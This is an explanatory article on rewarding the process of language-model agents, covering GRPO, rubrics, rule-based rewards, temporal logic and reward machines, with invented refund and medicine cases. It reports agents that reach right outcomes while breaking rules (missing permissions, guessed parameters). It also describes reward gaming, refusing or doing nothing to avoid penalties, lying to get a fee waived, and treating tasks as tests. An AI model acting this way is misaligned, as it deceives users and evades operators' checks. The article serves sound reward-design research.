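# Rewarding how a language model works: process-level objectives such as evidence before conclusions and checked parameters before tool calls

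## What a process-level objective is, and why scoring the answer misses it

A process-level objective is a requirement on what a language model does on the way to its answer. For example, a hospital might want a model to consult evidence before it draws a medical conclusion, and a shop might want it to confirm an order number before it issues a refund. The usual target of training is a correct answer or a finished task. A process-level objective differs because the model can meet or break it whether or not its final answer is right.

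Developers often train a model by having it attempt a task, scoring the attempt, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The final result is the easiest part to score, such as whether a number matches the answer key or a database holds the right record. If the model skips a check and this happens to do no harm, the score doesn't reflect the omission. Since 2022 researchers have also tried scoring the intermediate steps, first in school mathematics and later in coding, medicine and work with software tools.

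### Three cases

In the first of three invented cases, a user asks whether she can take two common medicines together. The model, which can search clinical references, begins its reasoning by concluding that the combination is safe. It then runs a search, picks a page that supports this conclusion, and cites it in the answer. The conclusion is correct, but the search came too late to change it. The prompt in *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a system for medical question answering, rules out this order by requiring the model to retrieve evidence and reason from it before giving a final answer.

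In the second case, a customer writes that her headphones arrived broken and asks for a refund. The refund tool takes an order number as a parameter, but she has not given one. Her account lists two recent orders. The model enters the number of the newer order without opening either, and that order happens to be the one for the headphones.

In the third, a parent asks how much of a fever medicine to give a small child. The model works out the right dose for the child's weight but leaves out how many doses a day are safe, which illnesses rule the medicine out, and when to call a doctor.

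A grader who has only the correct answer to check against would pass all three. To see the fault, the grader needs the whole trajectory, which is everything the model produces and receives on one task: its reasoning, its tool calls, the tool results and the answer. A step is any part of the trajectory that gets its own score, such as a sentence, a block of reasoning, a tool call or a turn of conversation. In the refund case, the fault is in one step, the call to the refund tool. The fault in the dosing case is an omission, since every sentence is true.

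### How reinforcement learning uses a score

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each thing the model could write or do next, given what has happened so far. A reward is a number that rates what the policy did. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make actions with high reward more probable. An outcome reward scores only the final answer or end state, while a process reward scores intermediate behaviour.

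*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) compares process and outcome supervision theoretically. It defines process supervision as a reward at every step, and outcome supervision as the sum of those rewards, revealed once the trajectory is complete. Under these definitions, a bad step still lowers the total, but the learner has to work out which step lowered it. The refund case is worse because a program that checks whether the right order got its refund never subtracts anything for the guess, so the learner has no penalty to trace.

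The arithmetic is easy to follow in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced to save the cost of an older method. The older method trains a second model to help judge how much reward to expect. GRPO samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same task and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. Attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

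$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Under an outcome reward, every token of the attempt (a token is a word or piece of a word) carries this same advantage. Training makes the tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, within limits that keep any one update small.

Suppose the model attempts the refund task four times. Attempts 1 and 2 open the order before paying, and attempts 3 and 4 guess. Their advantages depend on what the reward counts:

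| Attempt | Opened the order first? | Outcome reward, all four succeed | Outcome reward, attempt 2 fails | Reward for opening the order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0 | +0.58 | +1 |
| 2 | yes | 0 | −1.73 | +1 |
| 3 | no | 0 | +0.58 | −1 |
| 4 | no | 0 | +0.58 | −1 |

When all four succeed, every reward is 1, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0. The formula then gives 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, so standard implementations set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward-driven part of the training objective then has zero gradient. The four attempts therefore leave the policy unchanged, except through any separate penalty for drifting from a reference model, and training cannot distinguish the two careful attempts from the two guesses.

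*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such tasks zero-variance prompts. With a yes-or-no reward, they arise when every attempt in a group succeeds or every attempt fails, and all-success groups become more common as a model improves. If each attempt independently has a 90 percent chance of success, about 66 percent of groups of four will have identical rewards ($0.9^4 + 0.1^4$).

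Now suppose attempt 2 opens the order, but then the refund tool times out and the model ends the attempt. The rewards are 1, 0, 1, 1, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Both guesses get a positive advantage, while attempt 2 is penalized on every token, including those in the careful check. The penalty is large partly because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies advantages when rewards in a group vary little. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this bias and a proposal to drop the division.

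Across thousands of groups, such accidents partly cancel, leaving a push towards whatever helps the outcome. If guessed order numbers often turn out wrong, outcome reward alone can teach the model to check them. If the guesses are nearly always right, or the check sometimes derails the task, the same reward will leave the rate of checking unchanged or reduce it. The last column of the table cleanly separates the careful attempts from the guesses. But a model trained on that column alone would learn nothing about refunding the right order, so developers usually need a mix of outcome and process rewards.

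GRPO can also take a separate reward for each step. In Shao and colleagues' version, the algorithm normalizes all the step rewards in the group together, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards for its own step and all later steps.

### Successful runs that break the rules

Evaluations from 2026 suggest that agents, models that act through software tools over many steps, often reach the right result while breaking rules about how to reach it. In *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 120 simulated customer-service tasks in banking, healthcare and four other regulated fields. In the opening example, two agents file the same dispute over a bank transaction, but only one tells the customer that the bank needs written confirmation and where to send it. US Regulation E requires that notice when a bank asks for written confirmation of a spoken complaint.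 Of 840 runs, 69.3 percent reached the right final state, but only 13.8 percent also passed the process check. An outcome check alone would therefore have accepted 466 runs that failed the process check, 80 percent of all the runs it accepted.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) reports a much lower share among agents that arrange care for patients. Of the 921 runs that achieved every required outcome, 254 (28 percent) broke at least one rule, and some broke more than one. In 164 the agent lacked a necessary permission, and in 126 it acted or wrote without the evidence it needed, which is close to what goes wrong in the invented refund. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports shares from 27 to 78 percent for three models tested on airline and retail service.

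These percentages depend as much on how strict the rules are as on how the models behave. Yu and colleagues fail a run for any adverse finding, however minor, and use a language model for part of the judgement. Vasudevan and colleagues use only deterministic checks, and exclude 134 conduct rules from the grade because checking them would require someone to interpret the transcript. Some violations are also mild. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which looks for broken procedures in runs with perfect outcome scores, includes agents that did sums in their text when the rules required a calculator tool. Even so, the lowest of these figures is about one in four successful runs, and an outcome reward would have given those runs full marks.

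### Progress scores and compliance scores

Once a developer decides to score steps, there is a choice about what the score should measure. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe models that score a step for its correctness, its plausibility or its progress, all under the one name. A process reward model (PRM) is a trained model that scores the steps of a trajectory. For norms of conduct the difference that matters is between progress and compliance. A progress score estimates how likely a step is to lead to a right answer:

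$$\text{progress}_t = P(\text{right outcome} \mid \text{trajectory up to step } t)$$

A compliance score is 1 if the step met a stated requirement and 0 if it did not, whatever the outcome.

In the refund example, suppose the model is choosing between two orders and has a 60 percent chance of refunding the right one (the numbers here are invented). It asks the customer what colour the headphones were, and the chance rises to 95 percent. The question was useful, but no rule required it, so it earns nothing for compliance. Now suppose shop policy requires the model to read the order number back to the customer before every refund, and this customer has just typed the correct number herself. The chance of success is 99 percent both before and after the read-back. Training that rewards only gains in progress would reinforce the question about colour but not the required read-back.

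Many such requirements help on average, and a progress estimate based on enough runs will credit the read-back with the occasional mistake it catches. But that credit shrinks as mistakes become rarer, and it covers only the harms that the outcome check counts. The Regulation E notice is for the customer's benefit and adds nothing to the dispute record, so if the outcome check examines only the record, averaging over more runs would not give the notice a progress value.

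### Origins in mathematics, and the spread to agents

Research on process supervision developed largely in math, where a correct step is usually also progress toward the answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a natural-language task, using grade-school word problems. They trained two kinds of reward model. The outcome-supervised model learned to predict, at each step, whether the final answer would be right, so its score measures progress. The process-supervised model learned from human annotations to predict whether the steps so far were correct.

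With a reward model choosing among sampled solutions, final answers were about equally accurate, with 16.6 percent wrong after outcome-based training and 14.8 percent wrong after imitation of human worked solutions. The reasoning differed more. Among problems with a right final answer, a model trained on final answers alone still made a reasoning mistake in 12.4 percent, against 3.8 percent for a model trained on worked solutions and step-by-step scores. One faulty solution includes the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reaches the right number of face masks. These reasoning figures are noisy. The 12.4 percent would be 2.1 percent if both annotators had to flag a mistake, and 22.8 percent if only one did.

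In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems than the earlier study and collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. They had a model write many solutions to each problem and a reward model pick one, without training the problem-solving model by reinforcement learning. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of 500 held-out problems and beat the outcome-supervised model at every number of samples they tried. They attribute this to credit assignment, the work of deciding which steps to strengthen or weaken. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so the position of the first error is much more informative than the fact that the solution failed. They attribute the near tie in the earlier study to scale, since a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision.

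Their labelling instructions distinguish sound steps from useful ones. Labellers marked a step as neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and as positive if it also moved towards the solution. Early in the project, some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were each sensible but made little progress.

A mathematical step is right or wrong by the standards of mathematics, but most norms of conduct have no comparable standard. A lucky guess about a refund is an error only because somebody decided that the model should check. Mathematics also favors outcome reward because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome-supervised reward model agreed with human step labels 85 percent of the time, but with the kind of label it had trained on only 77 percent of the time. They cautioned against expecting this elsewhere,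 because in other settings bad conduct can raise the score, as when a model manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied. Lightman and colleagues likewise said it was unknown how far their results apply beyond mathematics.

Process reward models have spread nonetheless, and Zheng and colleagues list uses in code, translation, robotics, medicine, finance and interactive agents. Some of this work rewards conduct fairly directly. *FaithMed* (2026), for example, gives a medical model credit for asking a precise clinical question, finding relevant evidence and appraising it. The agent models in the survey tend instead to reward meaningful progress and cut off dead ends early. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points to a reason. The correctness of a single action is seldom clear-cut, so developers have to estimate it from eventual outcomes. That estimate has the same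 gap as the outcome check. If guessed and confirmed order numbers lead to the right refund equally often, it will rate them alike. A developer who wants the model to confirm order numbers therefore has to write that requirement down and score it directly.

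## Turning a written norm into conditions that can be checked

Some developers publish the norms they want their models to follow, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Before anyone can score a trajectory against a sentence from either document, someone has to decide which situations the sentence covers and what would prove that the model followed it.

### What the published norms leave to judgement

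OpenAI issued the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organized it around five values, including honesty, harm minimization and care. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should be transparent about what they know and do not know. An August update had already added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

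In the example of the child's fever medicine, the model can give the right dose for the child's weight but has no information about whether the child has a liver disease or had another dose an hour ago. No answer can list everything that is missing, so a grader has to decide which gaps matter and whether "check with your doctor" is specific enough to count.

Anthropic's constitution lists "Calibrated" among its honesty requirements, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. The January 2026 version, *Claude's constitution* by Askell and Carlsmith, says Claude should acknowledge uncertainty where it is relevant and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. To statisticians, a forecaster is calibrated if about 80 percent of the claims made with 80 percent confidence are true, and likewise for other levels of confidence. Calibration therefore has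 to be judged over many claims. If a model calls one pair of medicines "probably safe" and the pair is safe, nobody can tell from that answer alone whether the model is well calibrated. A developer can penalize each stated probability by its squared distance from the truth, which favours honest probabilities in the long run, but the model has to state a number and the developer needs an answer key.

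OpenAI once advised its earlier models to show their work before answering hard problems that need calculation, a norm close to "evidence before conclusions". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that by March 2026 its models were learning this through reinforcement learning. An outcome reward can teach it because working through a calculation first makes the answer more likely to be right. The search in the medicines case did not make the answer more likely to be right, because the model had already reached the correct conclusion.

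The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) notes that some tool calls, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are hard or impossible to reverse, and tells the model to "take extra care" with them. The passage doesn't specify how much care that requires. For a refund, it could mean opening the order, asking the customer, or both. OpenAI describes its guidance on side effects as a set of considerations to weigh against finishing the task quickly, among them avoiding irreversible actions and bad surprises. The January constitution asks for special caution before potentially destructive actions, and says that a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before one. This specifies when to check, but a grader still has to decide which actions are destructive and which pauses are worthwhile.

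Anthropic and OpenAI both leave room for judgement on purpose. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* describes the central aim as a good and wise agent that shows judgement in real decisions. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI likewise wants models to use good judgement where their instructions do not address the situation.

Some examples in the current Model Spec come much closer to a rule that a program could check. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who lets the model pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking. The model must still stop if the supplier's bank details have changed since the previous month. In another example, the model books a business trip within a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit, and may not exceed either even if doing so would serve the user. A program can compare two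 account numbers or add up a bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that several considerations already settle many of the new examples, so they teach little about difficult cases.

OpenAI's test for a good rule is whether a reader can take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader recognizes as clearly following or breaking the rule. "Be honest" is a good value by this account, but not a complete decision procedure. A developer can apply the same test to trajectories by having two people grade them separately and counting the disagreements. "Take extra care with refunds" would probably produce many disagreements, and "open the order before calling the refund tool" only a few.

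### The parts of a checkable condition

To get from the first wording to the second, the developer has to specify six things. The trigger is when the requirement applies. The required behaviour is what the model must then do, and the observable proof is what a grader must find in the trajectory to accept that the model did it. The deadline is the latest point at which the behaviour still counts. Exceptions are cases where the requirement doesn't apply, and precedence is which norm the model should follow if two conflict.

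Here is one way to fill them in for the three invented cases:

| Part | Combining two medicines | Refunding an order | Dosing a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The user asks whether two named medicines are safe together | The model calls the refund tool | The model gives a dose for a child |
| Required behaviour | Retrieve a clinical reference on the combination and reason from it | Open the order and confirm the customer and the item | Give the daily maximum, the illnesses that rule the medicine out, and the signs that call for a doctor |
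| Observable proof | A search result covering both medicines, and a cited passage that supports the conclusion | A tool result with this order number, this customer and the item she described | A sentence for each of the three facts, in agreement with a reference |
| Deadline | Before the first statement on whether the combination is safe | Before the refund call, and after the last change of order number | In the same message as the dose |
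| Exceptions | The user describes an emergency, and the model first tells her to call for help | A human employee has already confirmed the order in the log | None |
| Precedence | A request for a quick answer yields | The customer's wish to skip the check yields | A request for brevity shortens the three facts but does not remove them |

The choices in the table are debatable, but someone who disagrees can now point to a particular cell. A doctor, for example, might well add a fourth fact to the last column.

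A norm's compliance rate depends on whether it includes conversations where the norm's trigger never occurs. In logic, "if the model calls the refund tool, it has opened the order" is true whenever the model doesn't call the tool. Suppose 20 of 100 conversations contain a refund call, and the model opened the order first in 10 of them. Counting every conversation gives a compliance rate of 90 percent, while counting only those with a refund call gives 50 percent. A grader therefore needs a third mark besides "met" and "broken": "not applicable", for conversations without the trigger.

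Compliance is easiest to check where software keeps a log, which records when the model opened an order and what the tool returned. In the medicines case, the grader has to find the first statement about safety in free text, and "this is probably fine, but let me check" could count as a conclusion or as a guess the model has yet to check. Even with a clear rule for such statements, the grader can check only what the model wrote. If the model settled on an answer without writing it down and then searched for support, the trajectory would look compliant.

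The rule should list its exceptions in writing, or the model may make up its own. For example, it may exempt a refund that it takes to be a test. Mowshowitz quotes a root-level instruction in the new Model Spec that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a training run, unless explicitly told otherwise. This instruction suits reinforcement learning, where the refunds are usually simulated. Under the new text, the model also must not get around a prohibition by delegating, so the refund rule's trigger should include refund calls by any other agent that the model directs.

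OpenAI decides which instructions take precedence by ranking them by authority. In the 2025 version, root rules come first and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system-level instructions come next, followed by those of the developer who built the application, then the user's, and finally guidelines, which context is enough to override. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the October 2026 update put the control of side effects at user level. A user can explicitly override a default at that level. Someone who works alone with an assistant could therefore waive a check on her own files, but a shop's customer could not waive the order check if the shop, as the developer, had required it. The same sequence of tool calls can comply with the norm in one application and violate it in another, so a grader needs to see the instructions as well as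 the trajectory.

### From yes-or-no propositions to a reward

A developer can prompt a language model, called a judge, to do part of the grading by deciding whether a trajectory or answer meets a criterion. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI used a judge to turn a written safety policy into a reward. They wanted to replace much of the human feedback on safety, which is slow to collect and goes out of date when the policy changes.

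They first sorted user requests by the kind of reply the policy called for: an answer, a plain refusal, or a gentler refusal for sensitive subjects such as self-harm. They then broke the policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as "the reply contains a short apology," "the reply declines the request," and "the reply judges the user." For each kind of reply, they wrote rules that rank combinations of propositions. A plain refusal with a brief apology ranks above one that lectures the user, and both rank above a reply with forbidden content.

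A judge reads the request, the reply and one proposition at a time, and produces a probability that the proposition is true. The researchers combine these probabilities in a weighted sum and add it to the score of an ordinary reward model, which they had trained to recognize helpful replies:

$$R(p, c) = R_{\text{helpful}}(p, c) + \sum_i w_i \, \phi_i(p, c)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $c$ is the reply, $\phi_i$ is the judge's probability for proposition $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. To find the weights, the researchers generated replies with known combinations of propositions and compared them in pairs. The fitting procedure minimizes the average of

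$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R(p, c_{\text{worse}}) - R(p, c_{\text{better}})\big)$$

over the pairs. This loss is zero once the better reply leads by at least 1.

The same method would work for the fever medicine. Suppose the helpfulness model scores an answer that gives only the dose at 2.0 and a longer one that adds the limits at 1.6, because it has learned to prefer short answers. The propositions "gives the daily maximum" and "says when to call a doctor" start with weights of 0.5 and 0.4. The judge assigns them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 for the longer answer, and 0 for the shorter one. The longer answer then totals 1.6 + 0.475 + 0.36 = 2.435. Its lead is 0.435, so the loss is 0.565 and fitting will raise the weights. If the weights double, the longer answer scores 3.27 and the loss is zero.

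Mu and colleagues then trained the policy by reinforcement learning on the combined reward. They reported a score of 97.1 on a measure that combines avoiding unsafe replies with avoiding needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. The result concerns the style and content of refusals, where a judge can usually tell whether a proposition is true by reading the reply once. It does not show that a judge can follow a long series of tool calls, and judges also make errors.

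Later work groups such methods under rubrics, which are lists of criteria, usually yes-or-no, that a grader uses to judge a response or step. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* and require the criteria to be explicit, organized, separable and open to independent checking. They call a criterion atomic if it is a single yes-or-no proposition. They class the OpenAI method as atomic but output-level, since the judge sees the final reply. The final reply is enough for the fever medicine example, where all the evidence is in the answer, but the judge would also need the tool log for the refund example.

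One extension, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025), gives each training question its own weighted list of criteria. A judge can mark each criterion and a program can then take the weighted average, or the judge can read the whole list and return one overall score. If the weights are 5 for the right dose, 3 for the daily maximum, 2 for the illnesses that rule the medicine out and 2 for the warning signs, an answer that gives only the right dose earns 5/12, or 0.42, instead of the 1 it would earn against an answer key.

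Another extension applies the criteria to the steps before the answer rather than to the answer itself. Chen and colleagues list several such process-level systems from 2025 and 2026, and say their main motivation is to detect correct answers with flawed reasoning. The source of the criteria matters just as much. *AutoRubric-R1V* (2025), one of the systems in the survey, builds its criteria from checkpoints that recur across successful attempts at a problem. Such criteria describe how attempts usually succeed, so they are closer to progress scores than to norms of conduct. If successful refund attempts rarely include opening the order, the rubric will not include that check. Developers who want a norm of conduct need what Chen and colleagues call domain-norm rubrics, whose criteria come from professional standards such as statutes or financial guidelines.

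The survey cites evidence that checklists of separate criteria work better than reward models with a single overall score, and a finding that complex reward functions are hard to approximate with fixed rubrics. Separate criteria can also miss the order of actions, which matters when judging conduct. "The model opened the order" and "the model issued the refund" can both be true of a trajectory in which the refund came first.

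### Stating the order in temporal logic

A developer can state the required order of events in a proposition and have the judge decide whether it was followed. If a log records the events, a program can check their order exactly, and linear temporal logic is a standard language for writing such conditions. Amir Pnueli brought it into computer science in 1977 to reason about how programs behave over time. Its formulas are true or false of a sequence of steps, each with a list of the simple propositions that are true at that step.

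Two propositions are enough for the refund. Let "call" be true at a step where the model calls the refund tool, and "validated" at a step where the order tool returns an order that matches the customer and the item. The rule is

$$\neg \text{call} \;\; W \;\; \text{validated}$$

where $\neg$ means "not" and $W$ is the operator "weak until". A formula $a \; W \; b$ is true if $a$ holds at every step before the first step where $b$ holds. If $b$ never holds, then $a$ has to hold at every step. In words, the model makes no refund call until it has validated the order.

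The ordinary "until" operator, written $U$, would be wrong here because it also requires $b$ to happen at some point. If the customer leaves before the model has looked anything up, $\neg \text{call} \; U \; \text{validated}$ is false, even though the model has done nothing improper.

| Trajectory | Truth of the weak-until formula |
|---|---|
| Opens the order, details match, refunds it | True |
| Refunds the order, then opens it | False |
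| Opens the order, details do not match, asks the customer, conversation ends | True |
| Validates the headphones order, customer switches to her other order, model refunds that one unseen | True |

The result can depend on how the developer divides the trajectory into steps. The formula restricts only the steps before validation, so it is true even if validation and refund fall in the same step. Some models issue several tool calls at once, and if the program treats such a batch as one step, a refund that the model sent before seeing the order details can pass. The developer can prevent this by giving every call and every tool result its own step.

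The last row of the table is a more serious failure. Once the model has validated anything, the formula permits every later call. The rule has to start again when a value changes:

$$(\neg \text{call} \; W \; \text{validated}) \;\wedge\; G\big(\text{changed} \rightarrow (\neg \text{call} \; W \; \text{validated})\big)$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and", $G$ means "at every step", and "changed" is true when the customer or the model switches to another order. The longer formula is false for the last row, but it still permits the model to refund the same order twice, because a refund does not cancel the validation. If the shop wants a new validation before each refund, the developer can count every completed refund as a change.

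### A reward machine for the refund

A formula produces a single result for the whole trajectory. To penalize the step that broke the rule, the developer can convert the formula into a reward machine, which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A reward machine is a finite automaton: it has a small number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, and each move produces a reward.

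The refund rule needs only two states, "not validated" and "validated". The machine starts in the first:

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not validated | Order details match | Validated | 0 |
| Not validated | Refund call | Not validated | −1 |
| Not validated | Order changes | Not validated | 0 |
| Validated | Refund call | Validated | 0 |
| Validated | Order changes | Not validated | 0 |

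Any other event leaves the state unchanged and earns 0. Suppose the model opens the headphones order and the details match, so the machine moves to "validated". The customer then writes that she meant the other order, and the machine moves back. If the model refunds the other order without opening it, the machine produces −1 at that call. The total stays at 0 if the model opens that order first.

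The table has no positive reward for validating. If each validation earned 0.1, a model could alternate between two orders, check each ten times, and earn 2 before it refunded anything.

The state is necessary because the same refund call earns 0 after a valid check and −1 without one. Many reinforcement learning methods assume that the reward depends only on the current situation and action, and adding the machine's state to the situation makes this assumption hold. A language model's input usually includes the earlier conversation, which already shows whether the model opened the order. In that case, the machine mainly helps the developer decide where to apply the penalty.

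The published evidence that these methods help agents learn comes largely from robotics and simulated control, and none of the experiments described here trained a language model. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested reward machines in two grid worlds and in a simulated space of moving balls that the agent had to touch in a set order. Li, Vasile and Belta, in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2017), taught a robot arm to place bread in a toaster. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), used temporal logic to block unsafe actions in experiments that included a grid world, a simulated car and a water tank.

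If the event log is right, the automaton is as correct for a language model handling a refund as for a robot. Gains in learning speed may not carry over, because these agents had small sets of actions and some of the methods exploit the automaton's structure in ways that do not fit the usual training of language models. Events are also harder to detect. A simulator records exactly when a ball has been touched, but checking that "the order matches the item the customer described" may require a judge to decide whether "my broken headset" refers to the wireless earphones in the order.

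### Matching the value checked to the value used

The two-state machine can miss a refund on an unchecked order even when every event is identified correctly. Suppose the customer has orders 1041 and 1042. The model opens 1041, finds that the details match, and then enters 1042 in the refund tool. Neither the customer nor the model announced a change, so the machine receives only a match followed by a refund call and gives a reward of 0.

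The propositions cause this, because they have no place for an order number. "Validated" is true or false, and cannot be true *of* 1041. First-order temporal logic adds variables that range over values:

$$\forall x \; \big(\neg \text{call}(x) \;\; W \;\; \text{validated}(x)\big)$$

For every $x$, the model makes no refund call with $x$ until it has validated $x$. If $x$ is an order number, the refund of order 1042 now breaks the rule. If the tool also takes an amount and a destination account, $x$ should stand for all three values together. Otherwise a model could validate the right order and send the money to the wrong account.

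When the list of possible values is short, the developer can run a separate two-state machine for each value. Twenty orders need twenty machines, whereas a single automaton for all of them would have $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) states, because each order is either validated or not. Amounts and free text have too many possible values for this approach. Computer scientists have studied automata with registers, which can store a value and compare it with a later one. Others have built monitors that check computer system logs against policies in first-order temporal logic.

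For tool calls, a very simple program can check the norm. It keeps a set of validated combinations of parameter values. It adds a combination when a check succeeds, removes it when one of the underlying facts changes, and penalizes any call whose combination is not in the set. Storing only the latest validated order would be too strict, because the program would then penalize a model that checked order 1041, then order 1042, and then refunded order 1041.

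Exact matching can also be too strict. In the Model Spec's invoice example, the user approves any amount under $5,000, so the program should check that the amount is below the limit and require an exact match only for the supplier's bank details. Each parameter needs its own rule for comparing the value used with the approved value.

### Satisfying the rule by doing nothing

All of these formulas are true of a trajectory with no refund call, so a model that answers every customer with "please contact our support team" never breaks the rule. Computer scientists call a requirement that something bad never happens a safety property, and a requirement that something good eventually happens a liveness property. The rule "no call until validated" is a safety property, and the surest way to satisfy a safety property is generally to avoid the risky action altogether.

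Replacing weak until with ordinary until does not solve the problem. The model would then have to validate an order at some point, but it could stop there and still satisfy the formula. The developer has to demand the result separately:

$$\text{eligible} \rightarrow F(\text{refunded} \;\vee\; \text{justified stop})$$

where $F$ means "at some step from now on" and $\vee$ means "or". Since a conversation ends, the program can judge this demand at the last message.

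Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model that tries to check first completes 90 percent of refunds correctly but makes the tool call too early in 5 percent of conversations. Each early call incurs a penalty $\lambda$. If the reward consists only of this penalty, the model's average reward is $-0.05\lambda$, while doing nothing gives 0, so training favours doing nothing.

If each correct refund also earns a reward of 1, trying earns $0.9 - 0.05\lambda$, which is better than doing nothing unless $\lambda$ exceeds 18. A model that always guesses and is right 95 percent of the time earns $0.95 - \lambda$, so checking is worthwhile only if the penalty is above about 0.05. Penalties between about 0.05 and 18 therefore work, but the range is narrower when the task is hard. If the model completes only 10 percent of refunds and slips in 20 percent of conversations, doing nothing earns more than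 trying once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5.

The same problem arose in OpenAI's work on rule-based rewards, because a model can avoid producing forbidden content by refusing every request. Mu and colleagues therefore wrote rules that penalize the model for refusing requests it should answer.

The formula must include the justified stop because the right action is sometimes to leave the task unfinished. Clubic reports another example from the current Model Spec. A user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means. Customer service makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers, but the model may not invent a death in the family. It should tell the user that it failed and ask whether they will pay. A reward based only on whether the fee was cancelled would encourage the model to lie.

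But if every stop counted as justified, the model could again avoid the work by giving an excuse, so each stop needs its own observable proof. For a refund, that could be a failed tool call in the log, an order that does not match the customer's description, or a question the customer has not answered.

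## Scoring a step: rules, judges and trained reward models

### Cutting a trajectory into steps

Scoring steps requires deciding where each one begins and ends. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) split solutions at blank lines. *StepWiser* (2025) divides reasoning into coherent chunks, and one method in Zheng and colleagues' survey divides it according to the model's confidence. Agent trajectories already have boundaries between messages and tool calls. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and counted each block of reasoning, search query and answer as a step. *ClawTrack* (2026), an evaluation of autonomous agents, scores whole turns.

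The unit being scored determines which faults a score can locate. Suppose that in one turn of the refund conversation, the model reasons sensibly and then calls the refund tool for an order it never opened. A low score for the whole turn also penalizes the sensible reasoning, while scoring each tool call penalizes only the refund. Locating a wrong order number requires a smaller unit, the individual values inside the call.

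Small units are harder to judge alone. A scorer can't tell whether the model said "the combination is safe" too early without seeing what the model had read by then, so it normally gets the task and everything up to the end of the step. An omission has no step of its own, so if the model never says when to call a doctor, the developer has to attach the penalty to the message that gives the dose. Several steps can serve one purpose, so *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which evaluates agents that operate a computer, uses a judge to mark which subgoal each step targets and whether the step advances or completes it.

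Dividing reasoning into sensible steps doesn't guarantee useful scores. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports splitting reasoning at sentences, line breaks and explicit markup, and scoring the steps with judges, rules and heuristics. None of these methods gave a meaningful training signal for any of three model sizes on two datasets. Even the plausible scores applied only to one kind of task, such as linear algebra.

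### Programs, judges and process reward models

Developers have three main kinds of scorer to choose from:

| | Program | Prompted judge | Trained PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Logged events and parameter values | The task, the trajectory so far and a criterion in words | The task and the trajectory so far |
| Output | Met, broken or not applicable | A verdict, often with reasons | A number for each step, or reasons and a verdict |
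| Cost | Work to write the rule, then almost nothing per check | No training, but a call to a language model for each check | Many labelled steps and a training run, then cheaper checks |
| Typical error | Misses whatever the log or the rule leaves out | Misreads vague criteria and gives inconsistent verdicts | Repeats the errors in its labels and favours certain styles |
| Best suited to | Triggers, deadlines and exact values | Proof in free text, and exceptions that depend on meaning | Judgements that recur very often and have reliable labels |

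In the medicines case, a program can confirm that a search result arrived before the answer, but a judge has to decide whether the cited passage supports the conclusion. Training a PRM to make that judgement is worthwhile only if the developer needs it often enough to justify the cost of the labels.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes a programmatic check as "checked rather than predicted". The check needs no labelled steps, and it covers every case if the requirement concerns structure, such as the type of a value. It is weakest where ordinary language or messy events must be translated into something the program can read. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels mathematical steps by translating them into Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. In one example, the step uses a true fact about divisibility, but the translation names the theorem in a form that the installed library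 does not accept, so the check fails and the pipeline labels the step a misapplied theorem. A refund check could fail in the same way if the shop renamed a field in its order log.

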